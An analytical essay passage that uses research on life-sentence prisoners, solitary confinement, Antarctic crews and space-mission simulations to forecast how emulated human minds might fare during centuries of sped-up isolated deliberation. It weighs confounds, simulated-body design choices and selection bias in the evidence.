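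Crewe and colleagues could partly check this. Longer-serving prisoners described their early years much as new prisoners described the present, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from differences between generations. Still, people who have accepted their sentence may remember its beginning as worse than it was, because that makes a better story. The Cambridge team addressed this problem by going back to the same people years later.

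### The same people, years later

Their second project ran from March 2020 to August 2023. According to Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2024), in *Life-Term Imprisonment From Young Adulthood*, the team interviewed 120 of the original 146 participants again and repeated the survey. (The first study's summary counts 147 interviews.) They reached 100 of the 110 who were still in prison and 20 of the 29 who were living outside. The other seven people are in neither group, and their outcomes matter for forecasting because the people who do worst are the most likely to drop out of a study.

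At least five years passed between each person's two interviews, so the project covers more than 600 person-years, compared with 18 for the long space missions. But the team saw each person only twice, so the interviews would show little change if somebody had broken down and recovered in between. Following people over time also does not separate the effects of time served from events that affect everyone. The project started in the month when English prisons stopped family visits because of Covid-19, and the most severe problem reported in the survey had been missing somebody.

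The main result published so far is about emotion. Crewe (2024), in *‘Sedative Coping’, Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences*, tries to explain why long-term prisoners can seem mature in custody yet struggle outside. It argues that people get through life sentences by managing and suppressing what they feel, and that this habit causes trouble after release. Russell Webster's blog summary, *“Sedative coping” in life sentence prisoners*, quotes several of the interviewees. Many said they had become kinder, less impulsive and more self-aware, and many of these also said they had become emotionally blunt. One described himself as emotionless and unable to grieve. Some who had been released knew what they ought to feel but could not feel it, and others found the return of strong feelings overwhelming.

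This resembles the "psychological hibernation" that researchers suspected at the Concordia station in Antarctica, but it may last for decades. A mood questionnaire could easily record this kind of damage as good health. In the running example, the deliberator in year 40 might be patient, reasonable and pleasant to talk to, but no longer feel very much when considering what might happen to other people. Whether that makes moral judgement worse is a philosophical question. Some philosophers would consider it an advantage, but the person who began the deliberation might well have rejected the change.

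Another publication, *Women's lives after life imprisonment in the shadow of notoriety* (2025), examines how a murder conviction disrupts women's return to the community, a problem with no obvious counterpart for an emulation. According to the project's web page, the Prisons Research Centre's *Life imprisonment from young adulthood*, a second book on the study is expected by mid-2027. Until then, the interviews are better evidence for the direction of change than for how common it is.

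*The challenges and needs of people serving long life sentences* (Wright, Hulley and Crewe, 2021), a review of the research, describes how some people held well beyond their minimum term become fatalistic and some stop trying to get out. In the survey, the men past their minimum term had the lowest average scores in seven of the nine groups of problems, all except anxiety about release and problems with progressing through the prison system. Those low scores might reflect contentment, relief at having moved to an easier prison, or resignation. A deliberator who was free to stop might likewise lose interest in stopping, so an overseer couldn't treat the choice to continue as proof that all was well.

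### Diagnoses before and after three years

Studies that follow prisoners with proper psychiatric interviews are rare. Gabrysch, Fritsch and colleagues (2019) describe one they carried out in Chile in *Mental disorders and mental health symptoms during imprisonment*. In 2013 they assessed 427 randomly chosen people within their first weeks in prison in Santiago. Three years later, 78 of them were in prison, and 73 took part again.

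Over three years, the number with major depression fell from 47 of the 73 (64%) to 23 (32%), and the number with psychosis fell from 22 to 10. But the first few weeks in prison are a bad baseline, since almost any later point is likely to look better. Also, 37 of the 73 had been out of prison at least once during the study. They improved more than those who had not, which is some reason to include real breaks in a long deliberation.

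A deliberator would presumably start in good health, so the prisoners who were well on arrival matter most for the forecast. Of the 26 who did not have depression at intake, six (23%) had it three years later. Of the 51 without psychosis, three (about 6%) had developed it. These samples are very small and come from overcrowded prisons where many people had drug problems, so nobody should extrapolate the rates to 300 years. They do show that some people can become ill even while the average falls. People who worked or studied in prison improved more than those who did neither, although healthier people may have found it easier to get work.

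### Reasoning in older prisoners

Prison research also bears on the loss of reasoning ability, which the mission studies barely tested. Older studies, summarised by Crewe and colleagues, compared prisoners who had served different lengths of time and generally found no decline in mental abilities or self-esteem. More recent work on ageing prisoners has found much worse outcomes.

*Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* (Veggi and Roveta, 2025) reviews studies of cognitive decline in prisoners. In one American study, 70% of prisoners over 55 scored low enough on a short screening test to suggest at least mild impairment. Another found that people who had been in prison were 2.7 times as likely to develop dementia. Imprisonment has been linked to later impairment about as strongly as the best-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease,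 and more strongly in people who served longer.

Imprisonment itself may not explain those results, because prisoners differ from other people in many ways that affect the brain. Between 25% and 87% have had a traumatic brain injury, depending on the study, compared with about 8% of the general population. Drug use, heavy smoking and poor schooling are also common. Even the stronger link with longer sentences is not conclusive, because the people who serve longest may also have had the most injuries and used the most drugs. American estimates of dementia among prisoners also vary widely, from 1% to 44%.

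Some of the proposed causes could still apply to an emulation. Veggi and Roveta mention loneliness, chronic stress and a lack of mental stimulation. A deliberator would have plenty to think about, but decades on one subject may not provide much stimulation. The prison research is a reason to watch for a decline in reasoning, but it gives no usable rate of decline.

### One year in solitary in Colorado

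The data so far come from people who lived among others. Hulley and colleagues warn that prisoners in American solitary confinement probably have notably different experiences. Solitary confinement is the closer match for an emulated mind deliberating without companions that run at the same speed.

The most disputed study of prison isolation, *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), followed about 250 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Administrative segregation means keeping a prisoner alone in a cell for about 23 hours a day because officials consider him dangerous to the running of the prison. Some of the men were in segregation, some in ordinary prisons, and some in a prison for people with psychiatric needs. The segregated and ordinary groups each included men with and without mental illness. Roughly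 every three months, the men filled in standard questionnaires about symptoms such as anxiety, depression and hostility.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the segregated men did not deteriorate more than the others. All the groups had more symptoms than people outside prison, and all improved slightly over the year in a similar pattern. Men with mental illness did worse than men without it wherever they lived, but segregation did not seem to make them decline faster.

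In 2011, soon after the study came out, the psychiatrists Stuart Grassian and Terry Kupers, who had both spent years interviewing isolated prisoners, objected that it relied on forms that men filled in for a researcher they had little reason to trust. They pointed out that prison records showed more psychiatric emergencies among the segregated men, and argued that these should have counted for more than small changes in questionnaire scores.

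The psychologist Craig Haney raised a more basic problem in a 2018 review. Men normally spend time in punishment cells before officials move them to long-term segregation, so the segregated group had already been isolated when the researchers took their first measurements. Some of the comparison group also spent time in isolation during the year. If isolation does most of its harm in the first few weeks, most of the harm would have happened before the study began. And if both groups spent time in isolation, their scores would look alike even if isolation was very harmful.

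O'Keefe and the psychiatrist Jeffrey Metzner defended the work, saying that the team had used established tests and had collected ratings from staff as well as prisoners. They also said that the results did not justify solitary confinement and might not hold in harsher prisons. In a 2013 article on the same data, the team asked other researchers to repeat the study.

That defence rebuts the charge that the researchers had set out to excuse segregation, but not Haney's point about timing. The study can support the modest conclusion that men who had already been through the first weeks of isolation did not, on average, get much worse over the following year. This is still useful, because a forecaster needs to know whether harm keeps growing or levels off. But it gives little indication of how much harm had already happened, and a deliberator would live through that year within the first nine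 hours of the run.

### Decades alone

No study has followed a group of people through decades of solitary confinement, so we have only individual cases. The best known is Albert Woodfox, whom Louisiana held in solitary for more than 40 years, from 1972 until shortly before his release in February 2016. Officials blamed him for killing a prison guard, which he always denied. His cell was about six feet by nine, and he usually had one hour a day outside it.

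Woodfox gave lectures and interviews after his release, and published a memoir, *Solitary*, in 2019. In it he describes attacks of claustrophobia so bad that he could not lie down, and also years of reading, studying law and teaching other men. He kept to political principles he had adopted as a young member of the Black Panther Party, and credited them with getting him through. He may be the best evidence that a person can spend four decades mostly alone and still reason clearly and care about other people. A deliberator would complete four decades of experience on the sixteenth day of the run.

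But Woodfox still had contact with other people. He could shout to the men in neighbouring cells, and they argued, played games and passed messages. He had letters, visitors, lawyers and a campaign for his release. Two friends from the same political group, Robert King and Herman Wallace, were in solitary in the same prison for about 29 and 41 years respectively. King also became a public speaker after his release in 2001. Wallace died of cancer three days after he left prison in 2013. The three men had a shared cause and supported one another, so even their cases are partly evidence about a small society. Memoirs of solitary also probably overrepresent people who coped, because those who break down rarely write them.

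Thomas Silverstein had much less company. Federal officials kept him apart from other prisoners from 1983, when he killed a guard, until he died in 2019, and for much of that time he saw hardly anyone but staff. He became a skilled artist in his cell, but he told a court that the isolation had damaged his memory and concentration and left him anxious around people. The government disputed how serious the damage was, and nobody had tested him regularly from the beginning, so the court could not compare his condition with what it had been before. Silverstein still had guards walking past his door at ordinary human speed, and a lone emulation running 1,000 times faster would lack even that contact.

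## Removing hardship, coercion and bodily effects

An emulated mind would not run short of oxygen, share a prison wing with violent men or have a murder conviction. The crews and prisoners in the studies faced some of these conditions as well as isolation. A forecaster who applies their rates of breakdown directly to an emulation may therefore blame isolation for harm that had other causes, a problem statisticians call confounding.

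### When a finding carries over

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out the conditions under which a causal result from one population applies to another, a property they call "transportability". In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They mean that researchers like to list what might go wrong when generalising a result, but rarely state what would have to be true for the result to generalise.

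Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of any given age in the same way in both cities, one can take the trial's result for each age group and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and do(*x*) means that the researchers imposed the treatment instead of letting people choose it. *P* refers to Los Angeles and *P*\* to New York.

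The same calculation works for isolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the people at an Antarctic station sleep out of step with their body clocks, and that 30% of that group become depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. The rate for the whole station is 14%. If a simulated sunrise kept every emulation's sleep in step with its body clock, the formula would give 10%.

But that is right only if bad sleep causes the depression. Perhaps anxious people both sleep badly and become depressed, and the sleep has no effect of its own. A better sunrise would then leave them just as anxious, and the forecast should stay at 14%. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language skills, which can stand in for age in a study that never recorded age. Both explanations can fit exactly the same data, so a forecaster has to know how sleep and depression work to choose between them.

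If isolation itself disturbs sleep, the forecaster needs to know how many emulations would sleep badly in isolation, because the number who sleep badly in ordinary life would be an underestimate.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw such assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a marker on every variable that may work differently in the two populations. Variables without a marker are assumed to work the same way in both. If every variable has a marker, nothing learned about the first population applies to the second. A chatbot trained on someone's letters would be close to that case. A faithful emulation shares the brain's mechanisms, so most of the markers belong on the body and the surroundings.

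The isolation studies don't meet the requirements of Pearl and Bareinboim's method. It starts from a randomised trial, and nobody has been randomly assigned to spend 520 days in a sealed habitat. Its formula also needs results for people in the emulation's circumstances, and no one has lived without a body or in a world where everyone outside was a thousand times slower.

### NASA's diagram without the spaceflight hazards

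Dev and colleagues describe a causal diagram for astronauts' mental health that NASA's Human System Risk Board accepted in 2020. The main hazard in the diagram is isolation and confinement, and the secondary hazards are distance from Earth and radiation. All of these affect psychological status (mood and motivation) and cognitive function (including attention, memory and reasoning), as do several other causes.

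| Cause in NASA's diagram | For a deliberator at 1,000× |
|---|---|
| Radiation | Gone |
| Altered gravity, including its effects on balance and eyesight | Gone |
| Carbon dioxide, low oxygen, poor nutrition, noise | Gone, unless the designer simulates them |
| Lost sleep | Depends on the simulated body |
| Distance from Earth | Replaced by the difference in speed, which delays replies far more |
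| Isolation and confinement | Stays |
| Relations with the rest of the crew | Stays, unless the deliberator is alone |
| Workload | Stays |
| Family and world events | Stays |
| Age, sex and genetic predisposition | Stays, because the emulation copies a particular person |

The deletions make less difference than the table suggests. Mars-500, CHAPEA and the Antarctic stations were all on the ground, so weightlessness and cosmic radiation caused none of the trouble there. Deleting those two causes improves a forecast based on spaceflight but does not change one based on practice missions, which supply most of the long records. The diagram also has no numbers on its arrows, so nobody can add up the deleted causes to work out what share of the risk has gone.

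News from home would be the strangest of the remaining causes for an emulation. If a parent outside fell ill and died within a week, the deliberator would experience that week as 19 years of waiting. NASA's remedies would also be hard to use, because most depend on live conversation or deliveries from Earth. A deliberator could have any number of simulated care packages, but would have to slow down to talk to a psychologist outside.

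Forecasts have been adjusted in this way before. Dev and colleagues reproduce an estimate by Jack Stuster, who studies isolated crews, of how often someone on a Mars mission would have a problem serious enough to need hospital care. Antarctic records suggested 6% a year. Stuster also calculated a version that kept 6% for the journeys but used 2% for the time on Mars, because the crew would be less confined there and would find the work new and fulfilling. For one astronaut on a 905-day mission, this cuts the risk from 14.9% to 8.9%. The reasons are sensible, but the whole reduction comes from the 2% figure, which is an assumption. A forecaster who lowers the estimated risk for an emulation because it would be comfortable is making the same kind of guess.

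### Grading the settings

Space agencies score practice missions on features such as isolation, risk and natural light to help researchers choose among them. Mogilever, Zuccarelli and colleagues (2018) stress in *Expedition Cognition* that the score should depend on how people experience a place. A cave can therefore be a better stand-in for a spacecraft than a replica is, if the people inside it feel more of the strains of spaceflight. The grades below follow that rule, and they are rough judgements that another forecaster could dispute.

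| Setting | Danger | Discomfort | Monotony | Coercion | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-500 and CHAPEA | Low | Moderate | High | Low | None |
| Chinese 180-day habitat | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low | None |
| Antarctic winter | High | High | High | Low, but no way out until spring | None |
| Space station | High | High | Moderate | Low, but hard to leave | None |
| Life sentence among other prisoners | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very high | Often heavy |
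| Decades in solitary | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high | Varies |

No two rows differ in only one column, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of danger or of coercion. Coercion and guilt are especially hard to separate, since almost everyone held for decades has been convicted of a terrible crime. Albert Woodfox, who always denied the killing that put him in solitary, is a rare case of coercion without guilt.

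The table is most useful for finding settings where hardship was already low. In 2016, four Chinese volunteers spent 180 days in a habitat with bedrooms, a gym and four greenhouses, which produced about 70% of their food. They were free to leave, and they called family and friends for half an hour every 15 days. Yuan, Custaud and colleagues found in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* (2019) that hostility and negative emotions fell during the stay. But overall activity dropped by a third to a half after the first month, and the questionnaires suggested boredom. One of the four clearly fared worse than the others, with more stress and anxiety, back pain and raised cortisol, a stress hormone.

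Mars-500 was also safe and voluntary, and one of its six crewmen reported persistent symptoms of depression. The measures differ, but across both crews about two people in ten had lasting trouble without danger or coercion. That rate is a better starting point for predicting how minds would bear comfortable deliberation than any figure from Antarctica or a prison, though it comes from only ten people.

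The wider research also suggests that hardship is not the main problem. *Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies from pandemics, spaceflight, submarines, Antarctica and laboratories. Almost everywhere, stress was associated with longer isolation, the expectation of longer isolation, confinement, and a lack of company and support. Cold, danger and bad food are not among these factors. A deliberator would face most of them, and would begin by expecting 300 years of isolation. The review also shows how hard it is to grade studies for coercion, since the reviewers recorded that neither of its Mars-500 papers stated whether the men could leave early.

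Coercion might also be worse for an emulation than for any prisoner, because whoever controls the computer controls the emulation's surroundings, memory and ability to die. Consent given beforehand would help, and the copy would remember giving it. But by year 50, that consent would have come from a much younger person who did not know what 50 years of deliberation would be like. An emulation would deserve the same low grade for coercion as Mars-500 only if it could stop at any time without asking anyone.

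### Simulated bodies

The physical hardship an emulation escapes depends on what kind of body it has. A faithful simulated body has working glands, a gut and a heart, so the emulated brain receives the same hormones and sensations as a living one. An edited body is similar, but its designers have changed some of the physiology, for example to prevent illness or limit stress hormones. The option that takes the least computation is to have no body, only a channel for words or perhaps for sights and sounds.

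An emulation with no body would have no aches, but it would be deprived of sensation. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026) reviews the effects of such deprivation on people. Sessions of half an hour to several hours in a dark, soundproof flotation tank can reduce anxiety, but prolonged deprivation has been linked to depression, a sense of unreality and hallucinations. The effects depend on the person, how long the deprivation lasts and whether they chose it. A short rest from the body might suit a deliberator, but 300 years without a body would be a new hardship.

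A body therefore seems necessary, and the designer has to decide how much of it to edit. The studies give some guidance on sleep, stress hormones and changes in the brain.

### Sleep and the daily clock

Light is the main signal that keeps the body's clock in time, and an Antarctic winter has very little of it. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* found that almost one in five of the winter staff's sleep episodes were out of step with their body clocks, and that people slept over an hour less during those episodes. On the space station Mir, researchers followed the body clock of the American astronaut Jerry Linenger over 112 days. They concluded that the clock might gradually stop keeping a 24-hour rhythm on flights longer than 100 days, as *Neuropsychological considerations for long-duration deep spaceflight* (Faerman, Clark and Sutton, 2023) reports. In the last third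 of the mission, Linenger answered mental tests faster but less accurately. These results come from one man, who had also had a lot of practice at the tests.

A faithfully simulated body would still have a circadian clock, but the designer could give it ideal light. A simulated day would last 86 seconds of outside time, and the sun could rise on schedule for 300 years. This would easily prevent insomnia caused by poor light, but not insomnia caused by worry, which may be more common in a comfortable habitat.

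A more radical edit would be to abolish sleep, which would add about 100 waking years to the run. Studies of rodents suggest that the brain clears waste about twice as fast during sleep, but an emulation would have no waste to clear unless someone programmed it in. However, sleep also seems to help the brain sort and store memories, and this probably depends on the activity of the neurons that the emulation copies. A deliberator who never slept might therefore remember the arguments badly. No human has gone without sleep for long enough to show what else would happen, so it would be safer to keep sleep and fix the light.

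Sleep is another case where a marker can be mistaken for a cause. Horvath (2025), in *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*, describes a study of 25 people who stayed at the Concordia station in Antarctica for an average of 12.7 months. Some areas of their brains were smaller just after the winter, and those who slept better lost less. This does not establish that better sleep would protect a deliberator, because Concordia stands at 3,232 metres, where the air is thin. *Living on the edge*, a study based on interviews with members of isolated crews, reports that low oxygen affected the thinking and sleep of most Concordia crew members, and that they were not sure why they slept badly. The good sleepers may simply have coped better with the altitude, which would explain their smaller losses without sleep having protected their brains.

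### Stress hormones

Cortisol rises when people are under strain. Marazziti and colleagues report no significant rise in the activity of the system that releases cortisol during a 105-day practice run for Mars-500, but a significant rise during the 520-day mission, along with reduced electrical activity in the cortex. This could mean that the body copes for a few months and then stops coping, or it could reflect a difference between two crews of six.

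Choukér and Stahn (2020), in *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history*, point out that being physically alone is not enough to make someone lonely. But feeling cut off triggers the body's stress responses. An emulated brain could feel cut off even in beautiful surroundings, and if its body were emulated faithfully, its cortisol would probably rise. The hippocampus, which is essential for memory, is especially vulnerable because it has an unusually large number of cortisol receptors.

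An edited body could limit cortisol to healthy levels. This might well protect memory, and it is probably the most attractive of the edits. But it needs care, because people whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol become exhausted and often low in mood. Cortisol also suppresses the brain's signal to make more of it, so a designer who blocks the hormone without adjusting that signal could put the brain into a state that is rare or unknown in living people.

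Removing the stress response might also hide loneliness without relieving it. A lonely deliberator could show few of the usual signs, and overseers would lose one of their best measurements. The long-serving prisoners who had dulled their own feelings also looked calm. If a deliberator's judgement about other people's suffering depends partly on being able to feel alarm, limiting the stress hormone could change its conclusions as well as its mood.

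### A smaller hippocampus after an Antarctic stay

The best-known evidence that isolation changes the brain comes from the physiologist Alexander Stahn and colleagues, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Five men and four women spent 14 months at Neumayer III, a German station in Antarctica, cut off from the outside world for nine of them. According to the Max Planck Society's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain* (2019), the researchers tested the crew's thinking, took regular blood samples, scanned their brains before and after the stay, and compared the crew with nine people who had stayed at home.

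Eight of the nine had scans. The dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in forming memories and in spatial thinking, shrank by 7.2%, give or take 3 points. That figure is for the dentate gyrus alone, though the medical news site the limbic describes it as a loss of brain volume. Some areas at the front of the brain also lost volume, including parts people use to hold information in mind and change their approach to a problem.

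The crew's blood levels of brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that promotes the growth of nerve cells and the connections between them, fell below their starting point within about three months. They had not recovered six weeks after the crew came home. The people whose BDNF fell most tended to lose more of the dentate gyrus and do worse on tests of spatial thinking and selective attention, the ability to ignore irrelevant information. Scores on other tests, including those of movement speed and dexterity, did not decline.

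Neumayer III is near sea level, so thin air is unlikely to explain the changes seen there. That makes the study more useful for this purpose than the larger one at Concordia. Zuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Chronic hypoxia reshapes the brain*, compared 44 young men who had moved to high altitude with 44 who lived lower down. Parts of the hippocampus were smaller in those who had moved, though their behaviour was not impaired. Concordia's altitude may therefore explain some of the change seen there.

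Changes seen after spaceflight have even more possible causes. Batool, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts Following a Mission*, scanned 17 astronauts before and after about six months on the International Space Station. The left hippocampus shrank 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% a year from normal ageing. The study could not separate the effects of isolation from those of weightlessness and radiation.

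Mars-500 had no altitude, danger or polar night, so it has the fewest confounds of these settings, but it also has the weakest evidence. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports changes in the brain's wiring near the right temple after the mission, in a region involved in attention and social understanding. But, as Choukér and Stahn caution, researchers had not shown a change over time in the same men, so the difference may have existed before the mission.

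Stahn suspects that monotony caused the brain shrinkage. According to Science News' *Scientists’ brains shrank a bit after an extended stay in Antarctica*, rats learn better when they have companions or interesting cages than when they live alone in bare ones. Stahn expected the shrinkage to be reversible, because the hippocampus responds to stimulation as readily as to stress. The Concordia study supports this, since most of the changes had reversed six months after people left. A deliberator would stay for 300 years, so the recovery is reassuring only if the designer can provide stimulation during the run.

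An emulated brain has no tissue to shrink, but the lost volume may reflect fewer new cells or thinner connections. If monotony weakens connections in a living brain, the learning rules of a faithful copy should weaken them too. The designers could count the connections directly, even daily, whereas Stahn's team had to infer changes from scans taken more than a year apart.

With edited physiology, the designers could hold BDNF at its starting level. That would help if the fall in BDNF caused the shrinkage. If monotony caused both, the edit would only treat a symptom, and the dentate gyrus might shrink anyway. A study of nine people is too small to show which is true. Changing the surroundings would be better because it should help in either case. Space agencies are testing virtual reality as a remedy for monotony, and an emulation could have a simulated world with seasons, cities and unfamiliar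 places to explore. However, Choukér and Stahn attribute the brain changes partly to a lack of varied company, and new people would be much harder to supply than landscapes.

### Why an easier life may not be a safer one

An emulation would face the same isolation as the people in the studies, but with fewer other problems. This would guarantee that it does better than they did only if the hardship, coercion and bodily effects it is spared did nothing but harm.

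Some of the hardships also helped people. Dev and colleagues list teamwork, workload, meaningful work and leadership among the factors that can either harm or protect people in space. The Mars-500 crew's confusion rose after their workload had fallen. Yuan and colleagues thought that daily work in the greenhouses might protect people from physical and mental decline. Those volunteers would have gone hungry if they hadn't tended the plants, and a simulated garden that feeds nobody might not have the same effect. Stuster's 2% figure for the surface of Mars also assumes that absorbing work keeps people well. Removing every chore from the deliberation could therefore remove some of what protects people.

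Danger may work in a similar way. A crew whose air supply depends on cooperation has a strong reason to repair a quarrel, but two deliberators in an endless simulated landscape could move far apart and never speak again. The evidence for this is thin. Faerman and colleagues note that practice missions cannot reproduce real danger, so Mars-500 and CHAPEA provide no evidence about its effect. Antarctic crews do face real danger, and their cohesion still fell sharply over the winter.

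Danger and overwork can also do obvious damage. In 1997 a supply craft hit Mir while the commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was steering it, and the crew nearly had to abandon the station. Tsibliyev had slept badly for two weeks and had only two days of rest in four months, and relations with mission control were poor. Nobody should add danger to a deliberation in the hope of bringing people together, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that removing danger only helps.

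An emulation could also fail in ways that no living brain can. If a fault cut off its simulated senses but left its mind running at a thousandfold speedup, ten minutes of outside time would last about seven subjective days. Male students in a 1969 experiment spent seven days alone in a small dome, but they had volunteered, had daylight hours and could ask to leave. An emulation cut off for an hour would spend six weeks without senses or any way to call for help. Pausing the mind would do no harm, so the system should pause it whenever the senses fail.

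Some of the failures would be psychological. Psychiatrists normally treat the belief that other people are inserting thoughts into one's mind as a symptom of psychosis, but for an emulation with edited physiology, the belief could be true. In year 80, a deliberator could reasonably ask whether the designers are responsible for the deliberator's contentment, and the designers' reassurance may not settle the question. The worry could damage trust between the deliberators and the people outside, and a psychiatrist would have trouble telling it from illness.

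In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram, faults peculiar to emulations would be extra arrows leading straight to the outcome, and the human data contain nothing equivalent. Reweighting the data on crews and prisoners therefore cannot show how strong these effects are. A forecaster can start from the trouble seen in safe, voluntary crews, but should be slow to lower that estimate just because the simulation is pleasant, and should count emulation faults as a separate risk.

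## Correcting for selected people and small numbers

The safe, voluntary crews that give a forecaster the best base rate were small, and space agencies had selected them carefully. Small numbers make the estimate uncertain, and more volunteers would reduce that uncertainty. Careful selection also biases the estimate, and that bias would remain even with ten thousand more people selected in the same way.

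### From applicant to published result

Forecasters usually learn how someone fared in isolation only if that person applied, was selected, stayed to the end and returned for later tests, and a researcher published the result. Each of these steps removes some people from the evidence.

People who would hate a sealed habitat rarely apply to live in one, so the crews are probably hardier than the public before anyone screens them. Space agencies then select among the applicants. *Cohort Profile* (Jacobs, Charvat and colleagues) describes all 360 astronauts NASA selected between 1959 and 2022. NASA chose each class from thousands of applicants and judged personality and fit with a team as well as health and skills. Practice missions screen people too. *Medical Support for Space Missions* (Fedyay, Niiazov and colleagues, 2023) describes the screening for the SIRIUS missions in Moscow, which included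 a review of medical records, psychological tests, an examination and a final decision by a medical commission.

Workers tend to be healthier than the general population because ill people seldom get or keep demanding jobs, which epidemiologists call the "healthy worker effect". Crew data therefore underestimate how badly isolation would affect an ordinary person. Selection into prison biases data the other way, because courts imprison many people who already have addictions, brain injuries or mental illness.

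The Space Shuttle's payload specialists, who flew to run a particular experiment and had less screening and training than astronauts, provide the closest thing to a test of how much screening helps. Dev and colleagues report that more payload specialists than astronauts described psychological difficulties in flight. In 1985, payload specialist Taylor Wang's experiment failed on the second day. When mission control refused him time to repair it, he threatened not to return to Earth. His crewmates took on some of his tasks so that he could fix it. Some commanders later padlocked the hatch when flying with payload specialists they did not know well.

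This suggests that screening works, but Dev and colleagues give another possible explanation. Payload specialists rarely flew twice, so they could admit to a bad time without losing anything, while astronauts hoping for another flight could not. The comparison therefore can't show whether the astronauts suffered less or only reported less.

Leaving early is the easiest selection step to overlook, because later accounts may omit the people who left. SIRIUS-21 began in Moscow on 4 November 2021 with six people and was to last 240 days. According to Elmoselhi, Shankhwar and colleagues (2024), in *Retinal vascular changes and arterial stiffness during 8-month isolation and confinement*, one withdrew after 33 days because of an unexpected health problem that followed a minor arm injury. In December 2021, ESA's *Fit for isolation* (2021) described a "crew of five". Anyone relying on that page would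 conclude that five out of five finished, when it was five out of six. Elmoselhi and colleagues could use the measurements of only four, and their table of participants describes those four as the crew members who completed the mission, although five did.

The withdrawal doesn't look like a mental breakdown. Statisticians would normally treat this person as "censored", which means counting the 33 days without a breakdown and assuming nothing about what would have happened later. That is right if the reason for leaving had nothing to do with how the person was coping. But someone who is struggling may be more willing to accept an injury as a reason to leave, and then censoring leaves out a failure and makes the forecast too optimistic. The same doubt would arise if a deliberator asked to stop in year 12 because of a fault in the simulated body.

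Health data collected after a mission depend on who returns for examination. Active astronauts need regular examinations to keep their flight status, so NASA loses track of hardly any of them. After retirement, attendance is voluntary, and nearly 75% have returned for an annual examination. Jacobs and colleagues mention poor health as one reason for staying away, which would make the retired group look healthier than it is. Frequent testing makes astronauts look less healthy, because it finds conditions that other people never learn they have. Surveys can also miss people. In one cited by Dev and colleagues, all 39 astronauts and cosmonauts who replied described a positive reaction to being in space, but those who disliked it may not have replied.

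Publication can bias a forecast in either direction. A dramatic breakdown makes a better paper than an uneventful winter, but an agency may prefer not to publicize a crew that fell apart. Tonon and colleagues' review of isolation studies excluded unpublished data, and several of the crews it included had only three to six members. With groups that small, one unpublished mission could change the overall findings. Valery Polyakov's 437 days on Mir are an extreme case of selection, because forecasters cite his flight for its length and would have cited someone else's if he had come home ill after 200 days.

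### People known because they wrote, or sued

Most people known for spending decades in solitary confinement are known for reasons connected with how they turned out. Albert Woodfox, for example, is known for his memoir. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people spend decades alone, 50 come out able to write a book, and five write one. A reader would find the same five authors who kept their minds even if all the other 995 people had kept theirs too.

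A memoir like Woodfox's proves that a person can endure long isolation without breaking down, but it is no evidence of how many do. It is also weak evidence about what helped. Woodfox credited his political principles, but other prisoners may have held theirs just as firmly, broken down anyway, and never written a book.

Thomas Silverstein's story became public partly through a lawsuit over his isolation, and a plaintiff has reason to describe harm. Cases known through courts therefore tend to make isolation look worse than it is, while cases known through publishers tend to make it look better. Averaging the two doesn't help, because it still leaves out the prisoners who neither wrote nor sued.

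Memoirs can correct official records on how hard it was to cope. Jerry Linenger, an American who lived on Mir, wrote that he was "astounded at how much I had underestimated the strain". The Soviet cosmonaut Valentin Lebedev wrote in his journal that his nerves were always on edge. Both finished their missions, so a count of completed flights would not show this strain.

Dev and colleagues also mention an analysis of four astronauts' memoirs in which all four described feeling more spiritual after their flights. If such a change lasted in a deliberator, it would be a change in values. However, astronauts who were changed by spaceflight are probably more likely to write about it.

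### Choosing whom to emulate

A defender of long deliberation could reply that most of this is irrelevant, because nobody proposes to emulate a person picked at random. If a project screened its candidates as strictly as NASA does, astronauts would be the right comparison, and lowering the forecast to correct for selection would be a mistake.

I think the reply works for the first two gates, because selection distorts a forecast only when the people observed differ from the people it is about, and the project controls who is emulated. It fails for the other three, because early departures, missing follow-up and unpublished problems distort the evidence about well-chosen people too.

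The reply also depends on screeners being able to recognise someone who would last for centuries, when they have only seen how people do over a year or so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 candidates have a 1% yearly rate of breakdown, the other half have a 10% rate, and nobody can tell them apart. About 495 of the sturdier group and 452 of the others would get through a one-year trial. Someone picked at random from those who passed would have a 52% chance of being from the sturdier group, compared with 50% without the trial.

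If the rates stay constant, 37% of the sturdy group would last a century, compared with about one in 22,000 of the others. The trial raises the chance that the chosen person lasts a century from 18.4% to 19.2%. A 20-year trial would raise it to about 32%. No space agency has run one, but a fast emulation could complete one in about a week.

Scores from a trial may not help much either. Five of the six Mars-500 men reported almost no depression, so their scores can't be used to rank them, and the sixth seems to have been the most candid. A project that rejected him and kept the other five might be selecting for concealment, which is a bad trait in someone overseers need to monitor.

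Strict screening also narrows whose values the deliberation starts from. Of NASA's 360 astronauts, 299 were men, 72% had been in the military and 83% had an advanced degree. A project that screened this strictly might gain some endurance, but it would find it harder to persuade everyone else that its conclusion represents their values.

### Fourteen people who stayed

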